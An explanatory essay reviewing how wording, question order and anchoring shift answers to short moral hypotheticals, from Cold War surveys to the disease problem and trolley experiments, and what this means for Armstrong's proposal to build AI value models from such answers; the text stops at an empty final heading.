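# Framing and question-order effects on answers to brief moral hypotheticals

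## What are brief moral hypotheticals, and why build values from them?

A brief moral hypothetical is a short imagined case with a question about what is right, permissible or preferable, which a person answers immediately. Philosophers use these cases to test moral theories, psychologists use them to study moral judgement, and pollsters ask similar questions about public policy. People's answers often change with details that seem irrelevant to the issue, such as a word, the order of the questions or a number mentioned earlier. Some people who work on AI safety would still like to infer a person's values from such answers, so the size and meaning of these changes matter to them.

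### The journalists survey

In a much-cited example from an early Cold War opinion survey in the United States, interviewers asked one group whether the country should let communist reporters come in and report the news as they saw it, and then whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. Another group heard the questions in the opposite order. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong quotes the results in his essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. When the communist question came first, 36% would admit communist reporters, and 66% then wanted American reporters admitted to Russia. When the American question came first, 90% wanted American reporters admitted, and 73% would then admit communist reporters.

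Armstrong writes of "1950 Americans", and *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), which reproduces the wording of both questions, also dates the study to 1950. That is the year the survey researchers Hyman and Sheatsley published their report. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), who cite the report in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, date the experiment itself to 1948. They also give 37% where the other two sources give 36%, a negligible difference.

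Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found an effect that Stark and colleagues describe as considerably smaller. Based on counts in Smith's chapter *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, about 57% of people were willing to admit communist reporters when that question came first, and about 76% when it came second. (Smith's column headings and text disagree about which order is which; these percentages follow the text.) The gap therefore fell from 36 points in 1948 to about 19 in 1980. Nearly all of the change came from people who were asked the communist question first, who had become much more willing to say yes. People who were asked the American question first were about as willing to admit communist reporters in 1980 as in 1948.

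The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who hears only about communist reporters thinks about communists, but someone who has just demanded access for American reporters notices that fairness requires the same for the other side. The norm also applies in the reverse order, which is why support for the American reporters was much lower among people who had first considered the communist ones. According to Stark and colleagues, this happens only if respondents accept the norm, like one party better than the other, and first think of the norm at the second question.

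Some of the 1980 data fit this well. Among people who would admit communist reporters, almost everyone thought Russia should admit American reporters, whichever question came first. Among people who would refuse communist reporters, 40% thought Russia should admit Americans when the American question came first, but only 22% did when the communist question came first. Smith's two groups of refusers are small (40 and 74 people), and they contain different kinds of people because the question order affected who refused.

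A related experiment gives better evidence. In 1947 an American poll asked whether labour unions, and whether businesses, should be free to give money to political campaigns. Support for union money was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it came second, while support for business money rose from 14% when asked first to 24% when asked second. Stark and colleagues repeated this between 2013 and 2015 with samples from ten countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people still preferred unions to businesses as donors, support for business money rose by about four to six points when that question came second. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people did not much prefer either, they found no reliable shift, a difference that the even-handedness account predicts.

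Stark and colleagues found no difference in the order effect by education. If educated people think of fairness without a prompt, order should have affected them less, and rising education might then have explained why the journalists effect shrank by 1980. Perhaps the effect shrank because Americans minded communist reporters less by then, but the counts aren't enough to tell.

The journalists survey is not typical, since textbooks repeat it because the shift was so large. NORC, the survey organisation at the University of Chicago, quotes Schuman and Presser's conclusion that order effects are neither pervasive nor rare. Kalton and Schuman (1982) note in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that researchers have often looked for order effects and found none, even between questions on closely related subjects.

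### Framing, order, anchoring and construal

The journalists survey shows an order effect, which is a change in the answer to an identically worded question caused by which questions came before it. The Journalist's Resource describes a moral example: in a national survey, Americans gave different opinions on the corporal punishment of children depending on whether they had first answered a question about domestic violence.

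A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same case in different words. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* describes a 1941 study by Rugg that asked some people whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet far more people would not allow the speeches than would forbid them. Much of the later research concerns valence framing, which describes the same outcome either positively (lives saved) or negatively (lives lost).

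Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen shifts their later numerical judgment towards it. It differs from an ordinary order effect because a number alone can cause it, even if the earlier material raises no moral consideration. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment in which interviewers asked some people whether their family income was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on until they said no. With others, the interviewers started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. In the rising version, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the falling version. Some of that gap may come from people who wanted the questions to stop. Income is a matter of fact, and most people have a fair idea of their own, so it would be surprising if judgments about, say, the right length of a prison sentence were much harder to sway.

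Construal is how a person pictures a case, for example as near and concrete or as distant and abstract. The questioner controls framing, order and anchors, while construal happens in the respondent's mind. The categories overlap because a change in wording may affect answers by changing how the respondent pictures the case. But construal can also vary when the wording stays the same, as when one reader imagines a famine in her own town and another imagines it on a map.

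### Stored and constructed preferences

How to interpret such a shift depends on what people do when they answer. They may already hold a preference and report it, in which case a clumsy question distorts the report and a better one would recover the preference. The psychologists best known for the rival view, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, argue that people often form a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind, which is called a constructed preference. Some of their evidence came from gambling. People who choose between two bets often take the one they are more likely to win, but set a higher selling price on the other, which has the bigger prize. If they were reporting a single stored ranking of the bets, they would favour the same one both times.

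Kalton and Schuman point out that a factual question has a true answer for each person, which can in principle be checked against another source, such as payroll records for a worker's earnings. Answers to opinion questions can't be checked this way. Researchers can give different versions of an opinion question to comparable groups and see whether the answers differ, but this usually doesn't show which version is best. For example, no outside record could show whether 37% or 73% of Americans really favoured admitting communist reporters in 1948.

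*Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* reports a telephone survey on abortion, welfare spending and other disputed subjects, and offers a plausible middle position. On this account, people have many stored beliefs that bear on such a question, but they form the verdict when asked. Many respondents retrieve only a sample of their beliefs, weighted towards whatever is easiest to recall at that moment, and earlier questions change what is easiest to recall. Armstrong reads the journalists survey in much the same way. He supposes that some people had firm convictions about press freedom or national security, but that most had soft versions of both, and the first question brought one of them to mind. He calls the values of this second group "underdetermined" and thinks it a mistake to ask which answer was the true one.

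The figures suggest that some people had a fixed answer and others did not. If hearing the American question first never turned a yes into a no, then about 37% of Americans would have admitted communist reporters in either order, 27% would have refused in either order, and 36% would have answered according to the order. The experiment could not identify the people in this last group, because each person heard only one version. Smith found something similar when he looked at how questions about social alienation (such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer) affected confidence in big companies. Asking them first cut the share with a great deal of confidence by 23 points among people in the middle of the alienation scale and by 6 points among the most alienated, but raised it among the least alienated. Smith suspected that many people in the middle group had no settled attitude,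 but he found very little evidence that they were less informed or less engaged.

So whether preferences are stored or constructed probably depends on the person and the subject. Construction is probably more common with unfamiliar subjects, which are the ones that interest Armstrong.

### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

An AI meant to act on someone's values needs an account of what those values are. Armstrong thinks watching the person is not enough, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and mistakes. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he instead uses what people would think if someone raised a question with them.

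He starts by observing that few of a person's preferences are present in their mind at any given moment. While writing the post, he was trying to explain an idea and wasn't thinking about his politics, his safety or his taste in music, though he could have brought any of these to mind if asked. Translators similarly know a great deal that they can't reach by introspection but can use once they have a sentence in front of them. A short question brings out a preference in the same way.

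Armstrong also formalizes this. A person has a mental model of some part of the world and uses it to compare two sets of imagined states, A and B. The sign of this comparison, J(A, B), shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so J(A, B) = −J(B, A). J is undefined for most pairs, because the person has never compared them. In his example about gossip, two people are having an affair and a third has a false belief about it. Someone who values honesty may judge that situation worse than an otherwise identical one in which the third person knows the truth.

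In Armstrong's scheme, a hypothetical is any short intervention that makes the person call up a model and make a judgement within it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, and the person doesn't have to say anything aloud. Armstrong imagines every short intervention that could come first in some limited period, perhaps a week, and pairs each with the model and judgement it would produce. Because nobody could carry out that many interventions on one person, he would have an AI estimate the results.

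The restrictions matter more than the formalism. The intervention must be short, and it must be the first in a short period. He wants something close to a first reaction, because a long exchange would "modify" the person and give the AI too much power to change the values it is supposed to reflect.

But Armstrong also wants people to judge issues they have never considered, so he uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that raise a new issue while changing the person as little as possible. One example is whether Neanderthals would have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. Another, for someone new to moral philosophy, is the trolley problem, about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Armstrong calls this the very first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should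 aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong's idea is much more modest than Yudkowsky's, because the person is no wiser or better informed than before and has only met a new problem.

A reader of the post asked whether such questions uncover a hidden preference or force a choice that could easily have gone the other way. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects answers to one-step hypotheticals to conflict with one another depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to everyday questions do. But he does not expect them to be random, and he treats the pattern of conflicts as information to use when combining the answers into a single set of values. Another commenter doubted that the formal scheme could handle even someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong replied that such preferences are conditional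 on circumstances. This reply is reasonable for choices between fruit, but less satisfying when the circumstance is the order of two questions about press freedom.

The journalists survey shows what his restrictions would and would not achieve. If every question has to be asked first, about 37% of answers will favour communist reporters and 90% will favour American ones. The 73% figure disappears, because it arose only when people had already answered another question. The rule keeps earlier questions from steering the answer, but it also keeps out the thought about fairness, which many of those people might have been glad to have. Someone also still has to choose between "allow" and "forbid", because the rule doesn't cover wording.

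Do shifts like these undermine values built from the answers? And who gains from the shifts if the person or AI writing the questions can predict which way each version will push the answers?

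## How much does wording change the answers?

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on wording is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease "expected to kill 600 people", and that scientists knew exactly what each of two programmes against it would achieve. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths. Both then answered the question "Which of the two programs would you favor?"

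| Version | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | A one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. Chosen by 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | A one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Chosen by 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so on the face of it the sure programme is the same in both versions, and so is the gamble. Yet support for the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the students read about deaths instead of lives saved.

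Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point, which the wording sets. They tend to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die". Each additional life also matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8, so the sure programme looks better. With the "die" wording, 400 certain deaths feel as bad as 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths only as bad as 16, so the gamble looks better.

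### Turning effect sizes into percentages

Researchers usually compare experiments by converting the results into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary within a group). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

These numbers are easier to grasp as shares of people. Suppose that people's inclinations to say yes to a question follow a bell curve, and that people say yes if their inclination is above a certain point. If a share p said yes with the original wording, and a new wording raises every inclination by d standard deviations, the new share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

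| Share saying yes at first | After d = 0.2 | After d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 69% |
| 70% | 77% | 85% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A medium effect shifts answers to an evenly split question by 19 percentage points, but only by 6 when 90% already agree, because few people are then close to changing their minds. The conversion is approximate, partly because researchers use several formulas to calculate d from percentages, and these give slightly different results.

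### Later versions of the disease problem

The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples, most of them American. They found d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 originally. Their test statistic implies a gap of about 28 percentage points, assuming that roughly half of respondents chose each option. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 31 samples and in the opposite direction in none, and it varied between samples no more than chance would predict.

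*Online panels in social science research* gives similar figures for online survey participants. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 73.7% chose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and 41.0% in the lives-lost version. The figures were 63.7% and 37.1% among people from another service, Prime Panels, who had passed a screening test.

*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger replication, conducted between March and May 2020. Among 88,181 people in 47 countries, the framing effect was d = 0.69. It was slightly larger among people who reported more stress or more concern about the virus, and roughly a fifth smaller among people who recognised the problem. The effect also differed between countries, which Klein and colleagues had not found with their narrower range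 of samples. The survey recruited volunteers through social media, and nearly three-quarters were women, so the national figures may not represent whole populations.

*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports an experiment in which wording made little difference. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined that they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They then chose between two ways of loosening the rules, with the same odds as in the original problem. The gap between the lives-saved and lives-lost versions was only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

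The lives-saved version may have helped shrink the gap by describing the sure option as saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easy to see that 400 would die. Gaines doubts that this is the main reason, because the results differed most from those of 1981 in the version about deaths. Perhaps months of argument about lockdowns had given people firmer views. But Gaines also compares this result with 11 others from 2020, and most of them show an effect at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues found, though none as large as the original. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a web page that tracks replications of the 1981 paper. Realism alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the effect.

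Gaines had a third group read a version that mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths. This group chose the sure option more often than either of the other two groups. Balanced wording therefore has its own effect on the answers and doesn't necessarily produce the average of the one-sided versions.

The size of the effect also depends on other features of the problem. *Reference-Point Theory* lists several that earlier researchers identified, including how desirable the victims are, how soon the outcomes would occur, how the experimenters present the options and whether people have to justify their choice.

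Wording may not affect what people do as much as it affects their answers. Rachev and colleagues found no link between the framing effect and how far people said they had gone to limit the spread of the virus. They also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) that found no effect of framing on whether people follow health advice. But a method that builds values out of answers to hypotheticals would still be affected by wording, even if people's behaviour were not.

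### Save or kill, allow or forbid

Trolley cases can test whether wording affects more than attitudes to risk, because their outcomes are certain, whereas the disease problem involves a gamble. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read a version about saving people and half read a version about killing them, with identical outcomes. In the trolley problem, for example, a writer can describe turning the switch as saving the five people on the main track or as killing the one on the side track. More people agreed to act in the "save" version.

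Both versions of the disease problem describe the fate of the same 600 people, but in the trolley problem "save" draws attention to the five people and "kill" to the one. Prospect theory explains answers to the disease problem by how people weigh a sure outcome against a gamble, so it does not apply directly to the trolley problem, which has no gamble.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, repeated the test with 591 undergraduates. They used the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Each student read a positive, neutral or negative version, with either 5 or 15 workers at risk. The wording changed the judgements, but its effect depended on the combination of dilemma and number of workers. Each of the twelve groups had only about 50 students,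 so the details of that pattern are probably not very reliable.

Wording can also matter when neither version mentions a good or bad outcome. In Rugg's 1941 study of "allow" and "forbid", 62% of people said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, while 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues repeated this too and report a very large effect, d = 1.96. If their two groups were about equal in size, that implies a gap of at least 66 points, which would mean that about two-thirds of people would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them. This is hard to believe, and the result needs to be checked against the raw answers before anyone relies on it. Rugg's 16-point gap is a more plausible estimate.

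### The meta-analysis of moral framing

The broadest evidence comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The team searched three databases, screened 3,613 articles and kept 109.

To qualify, an experiment had to present a moral case positively in one version and negatively in the other, with the same expected outcome in both. The case had to concern harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity (such as incest or cannibalism). The team left out experiments that changed the facts of the case, altered people's moods or observed behaviour in bargaining games. They also left out medical choices people made only for themselves, but kept those made for someone else.

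The meta-analysis's rules exclude questions that ask only for a choice or a preference, yet nearly half of its results come from the original disease problem, which asks which programme people favour. There is a case for including this problem because other people's lives depend on the choice, but it means the meta-analysis is not purely about judgements of right and wrong.

In between-subjects experiments, where each group sees one version, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), which would move an evenly split question to about 69%. In within-subjects experiments, where the same people see both versions, the average was 0.67. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing these two numbers because the second is scaled differently, by the variation in how much individuals change.

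The effects varied widely around the average. About 80% of the variation among the between-subjects results was beyond what sampling error would produce, and the estimated variance of the true effects was 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. A new pair of wordings could therefore make no difference or as much difference as the original disease problem did.

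McDonald and colleagues looked for features that might explain these differences:

| Comparison | Average effects (d) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives at risk or not | 0.51 and 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem or any other case | 0.55 and 0.46 | Yes |
| Original or modified disease problem | 0.54 and 0.53 | No |
| Students or non-students | 0.52 and 0.46 | No |
| In person or online | 0.50 and 0.50 | No |

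The type of case is the most important of these for anyone who wants to ask about new moral issues. The comparison between the disease problem and everything else included 243 results. Of those, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions, such as ones with a different catastrophe or number of lives at stake. Only 36 came from all other moral cases. If every result counted equally, those 36 would have to average about 0.28 to produce the published figures. This calculation is crude because the meta-analysis gave more weight to more precise results, but it suggests that wording matters less outside the disease problem and its modified versions.

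Publication bias may also inflate the average effect, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and small experiments that found little may never have appeared. McDonald and colleagues found two signs of this bias. Small experiments tended to report larger effects, and many results only just reached statistical significance. To correct for it, they used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical. It added 93 studies, and the average effect fell from 0.50 to 0.22 (with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28). An effect of 0.22 would shift an even split in answers to about 59–41.

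The corrected average of 0.22 is almost certainly too low for the disease problem. Klein and colleagues collected their data under a fixed plan and reported every sample, so selective publication can't explain their result of 0.60. McDonald and colleagues found a similar effect for the same problem, 0.55, before any correction. If the disease problem has an effect of 0.60 and makes up nearly half of the evidence, the other cases would need a slightly negative average to bring the overall average down to 0.22, and nobody has proposed that. Trim-and-fill treats the lopsided spread as a sign of missing studies, but small experiments might find larger effects for other reasons, such as the cases they use.

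An effect of about 0.6 is therefore a fair estimate for the disease problem. For other moral questions, a reasonable guess is between 0.2 and 0.3, with a wide range around it because there is much less evidence. A question such as whether living Neanderthals would have human rights seems more like these other questions than like the disease problem.

### How many people change their answers?

A gap between two groups does not show how many individuals would answer differently. Suppose that a share p of people say yes to one wording, and a share q of a comparable group say yes to the other. Let a be the share who would say yes to both, b the share who would say yes only to the first, and c the share who would say yes only to the second. Then p = a + b and q = a + c, so the share whose answer depends on the wording is

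b + c = p + q − 2a.

The experiment measures p and q but not a, the share who would say yes to both wordings. The share who change their answer is smallest when a equals the smaller of p and q, and it is then |p − q|, the gap itself. It is largest when as few people as possible say yes to both. If p and q add up to less than 1, a can be 0, and the share who change is p + q. If they add up to more than 1, a must be at least p + q − 1, so the share who change is at most 2 − p − q. The maximum is therefore the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

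| Experiment | Shares choosing the sure option | Least who change | Most who change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Mechanical Turk | 73.7% and 41.0% | 33% | 85% |
| Prime Panels | 63.7% and 37.1% | 27% | 99% |
| Gaines, people who knew nobody who had died of COVID-19 | 54% and 48% | 6% | 98% |

For the original disease problem, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. The share is exactly half if nobody moves against the trend, in which case 22% would always choose the sure programme, 28% would always gamble and 50% would follow the wording. The maximum is 94%, which would require 22% to choose the sure programme only when they read about deaths. A few people may react like that, but it would be strange if so many did, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 50% than to 94%.

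The assumption is riskier for other subjects. In Smith's study of confidence in big companies, the same earlier questions lowered confidence among most people but raised it among the least alienated. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel out, so a small gap between groups is weak evidence that individuals have stable answers. The 6-point difference in the last row of the table could occur even if nearly everyone changed their answer.

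In a 2016 review, Demaree-Cotton concluded that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change with framing. She treated the difference between groups as the share of people who change. McDonald and colleagues object that a gap of 20 points shows only that at least 20% would change, so 80% is the largest share who could be unaffected.

A between-subjects experiment also cannot show whether wording affects everyone a little or some people a lot. A d of 0.5 could mean that everyone's inclination shifts by half a standard deviation, or that half the population shifts by a full standard deviation and the rest don't shift. In the second case, it would help someone building values from the answers to find out which people, or which of a person's answers, are sensitive to wording, and to treat those answers with more caution.

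Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis showed both wordings to the same people, which is the obvious way to measure how much wording changes their answers. People who see both versions may notice the connection and make their answers match. Some would also answer the same question differently on another day, so a researcher has to ask some people the same version twice to isolate the effect of wording.

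## How much does the order of questions change the answers?

Most research on order effects in moral judgement uses the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, which psychologists often call Switch and Push. In both, a bystander can save five people by doing something that kills one, but people approve of diverting the trolley much more often than of pushing the man off the bridge. People's answer about one case can depend on whether they have already considered the other, as with the two questions in the journalists survey.

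### An experiment with philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, to academics in other subjects and to people who were not academics. The philosophers, about 280 of them, had a master's degree or a doctorate in the subject. The pairs concerned three distinctions that philosophers have long argued about:

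- Double effect: is it worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than as a side effect of helping them? These pairs resembled Switch and Push.
- Action and omission: is doing harm worse than allowing it? In one case someone snatches away a drowning person's life vest, and in the other someone fails to offer a drowning person a vest.
- Moral luck: can a bad result make one act worse than another when the two people behaved in the same way? One drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl.

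Everyone rated the cases on a seven-point scale. For Switch and Push, the order changed how many people gave both actions the same rating:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

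Most people who read Push first condemned pushing the man, and some of them then rated diverting the trolley as equally bad. People who read Switch first were less likely to give the two cases the same rating. As with wording, the gap between the two orders is only the minimum share of people affected, so at least 19% of the philosophers would have compared the cases differently if they had read them in the opposite order.

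The gaps in the table differ by no more than chance would produce. The pairs about omissions and luck also showed order effects about as large in philosophers as in other people. Across all the pairs, order affected philosophers' answers slightly more than other people's, but the difference was too close to chance to show that training in philosophy increases order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) again found substantial order effects among philosophers in a later experiment.

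### From cases to principles

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. People often use it to explain why diverting the trolley is acceptable and pushing the man is not.

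Philosophers who had read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine more often (62%) than those who had read Push first (46%). *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene, 2011) describes the first group as about 30% more likely to endorse it. That is the relative difference, and the absolute difference is 16 percentage points.

The order effect was even larger among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics. Of these specialists, 62% endorsed the doctrine when two pairs of cases both came in the order that makes the actions look different, compared with 29% when both pairs came in the order that makes the actions look alike. This subgroup had only 91 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that order affected specialists less than their colleagues.

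All the philosophers had read both cases before they reached this question, so both groups had the same information. Most likely, they used the doctrine of double effect to justify the ratings they had just given. Philosophers who had rated pushing as worse than diverting needed a reason for the difference and could cite the doctrine, while those who had rated the two the same had no use for it and may even have seen it as a mistake.

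Cushman and Greene think that people in general build their moral principles from their reactions to particular cases. They point out that people often judge in line with a principle they cannot state. They also cite experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned incest between siblings and kept that verdict even when the details of the story ruled out every reason they gave. But people do not accept every principle that fits their reactions. When they notice that they condemned one killing more than another only because it involved physical force, they often decide that force should not matter. One participant in an earlier experiment wrote of having been "fooled" by it. Such reflection removes some unwanted influences, though it evidently did not remove the effect of order from the philosophers' view of double effect.

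The order of the moral luck cases also changed which principle philosophers accepted, but the order of the cases about actions and omissions did not. No one tested whether the changes lasted. Schwitzgebel doubts that they did, and thinks it more likely that a philosopher's opinion varies from one occasion to the next.

Even a temporary shift matters when building values from people's answers, because a principle covers far more than the cases that prompted it. People apply the doctrine of double effect, for example, to bombing near civilians and to painkillers that may shorten a dying patient's life. If an AI recorded someone's principles just after a pair of trolley questions, the order of those questions could affect what it concluded about war and medicine. Asking people which principle they accept would also be a risky way to resolve conflicts between their answers, since their choice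 may only reflect the order of the cases.

### Push affects Switch more than Switch affects Push

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that reading Push first lowers approval of Switch, but reading Switch first has little effect on approval of Push. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first, compared with 78% when it followed Push. Pushing the man was acceptable to 48% in one order and 46% in the other. Lombrozo also found less approval of Switch after Push, but she was studying something else and did not discuss it.

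Petrinovich and O'Neill's data, from the same paper as their experiment on "save" and "kill", also fit the pattern. On a scale from −5 to +5, people's average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five who were dying. Ratings of those two killings hardly depended on the order.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people in Göttingen, using versions in which three people were in danger instead of five. They placed three other cases between Push and Switch to introduce the differences one at a time. Half of the participants worked from Push to Switch, and the other half worked from Switch to Push. Of the 20 who first rejected Push, 17 still opposed acting when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who first approved of Switch, 11 disapproved of acting when they reached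 Push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, found the same asymmetry in larger online samples. They also tested it with stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. In the shark story that corresponds to Switch, a bystander can save three swimmers by making a noise that drives the shark towards someone else. In the one that corresponds to Push, he can save them by shooting a person on the pier, who falls into the water and distracts the shark.

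The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (certainly should not act) to 6 (certainly should), with a midpoint of 3.5. The last column gives the change in Switch as Cohen's d, calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | Switch when first | Switch after Push | Push when first | Push after Switch | Change in Switch (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and colleagues, five cases in a row | 4.08 | 2.68 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.0 |
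| Wiegmann and Waldmann, three people in danger | 4.40 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 0.6 |
| The same test with new participants | 4.52 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 2.70 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 people in danger | 4.94 | 3.66 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 0.9 |
| Fire, shark and gas stories | 3.87 | 3.33 | 2.60 | 2.69 | 0.4 |

The effect of Push on Switch is therefore at least as large as the framing effect in most replications of the disease problem, which is about 0.6. The order effect is smaller in the stories without trolleys. The five-case experiment had the largest effect and was the only one in which approval clearly turned into disapproval. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that the gradual steps made it hard for people to see any case as very different from the one before. This is plausible, but each order had only 25 participants, and nobody has compared gradual steps with a direct jump in the same experiment.

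None of the changes in Push is statistically significant. However, in all four of Wiegmann and Waldmann's rows, Push scores slightly higher after Switch than before it, so Switch may have a small effect that these experiments could not reliably detect. Broeders and colleagues argued in 2011 that judgements of Push are the ones that change, but other researchers failed to replicate the results behind this claim.

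### Consistency, emotion or a causal picture?

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's explanation, people want to give the same verdict on actions with the same outcome. This alone would make them judge Push more leniently after Switch, as well as Switch more harshly after Push. But people also feel more strongly about Push, so when the two verdicts conflict, they change the one about Switch.

Another explanation is that emotion carries over from one question to the next. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction leads people to condemn pushing the man, while slower weighing of costs and benefits leads them to approve of diverting the trolley. If Push comes first, the aversion may linger and make Switch seem worse. Switch creates no aversion to carry over, so people who see it first react to Push as they usually would.

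Wiegmann and Waldmann propose instead that people transfer a causal picture from one case to the next. The two cases have different causal structures:

- Switch: diverting the trolley saves the group, and diverting the trolley also kills one person.
- Push: pushing the man kills him, and his death saves the group.

In Switch, the rescue does not depend on the death. If the trolley broke down just after the bystander diverted it, everyone would live. People can therefore focus on either the rescue or the death, and they normally focus on the rescue. In Push, they cannot work out how the action leads to the rescue without considering the death.

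After reading Push, people have in mind an action that leads to a death. Switch also has one, so it now looks more like killing. If they read Switch first, they have in mind an action that leads directly to a rescue, which Push lacks. Wiegmann and Waldmann add that one case can do little to change judgments of the other unless people normally judge the two differently.

They designed a reversed version of Push to separate this theory from the others. Three people are standing on the track, and a fourth is further along. The bystander can push the three to safety, but the trolley will then kill the fourth, whom their bodies would have shielded. Most people approve of pushing them. Like Push, the case involves shoving people and trading one life for three. A lingering aversion to Push should therefore make it seem worse, and so should a wish to treat equal outcomes equally. Under the causal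 theory, Push should not affect judgments of this case, because here the rescue leads to the death.

Neither case noticeably changed the ratings of the other. The reversed case scored 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push, while Push scored 2.08 when it came first and 2.20 after the reversed case. With 138 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the usual effect of Push on Switch. A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that pushing people to safety creates good feelings, which cancel the bad ones. Wiegmann and Waldmann answer that two later studies found no difference in emotional involvement between Switch and Push, although Greene's earlier brain scans had suggested one.

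Participants also directly rated each action on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after Push, while Push scored about 2.5 in either order. The theory predicts this pattern, but people who had come to disapprove of diverting the trolley might call it killing for that reason alone, which weakens the evidence for the theory.

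The version with 1,000 people in danger tested whether question order affects ratings of Switch only because people are less sure about that case. The larger number brought the average rating for Push closer to the middle of the scale and the average for Switch closer to the top. If uncertainty explained the asymmetry, order should then have affected Push more than Switch, but Switch was still the one it affected.

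### Teacups in place of people

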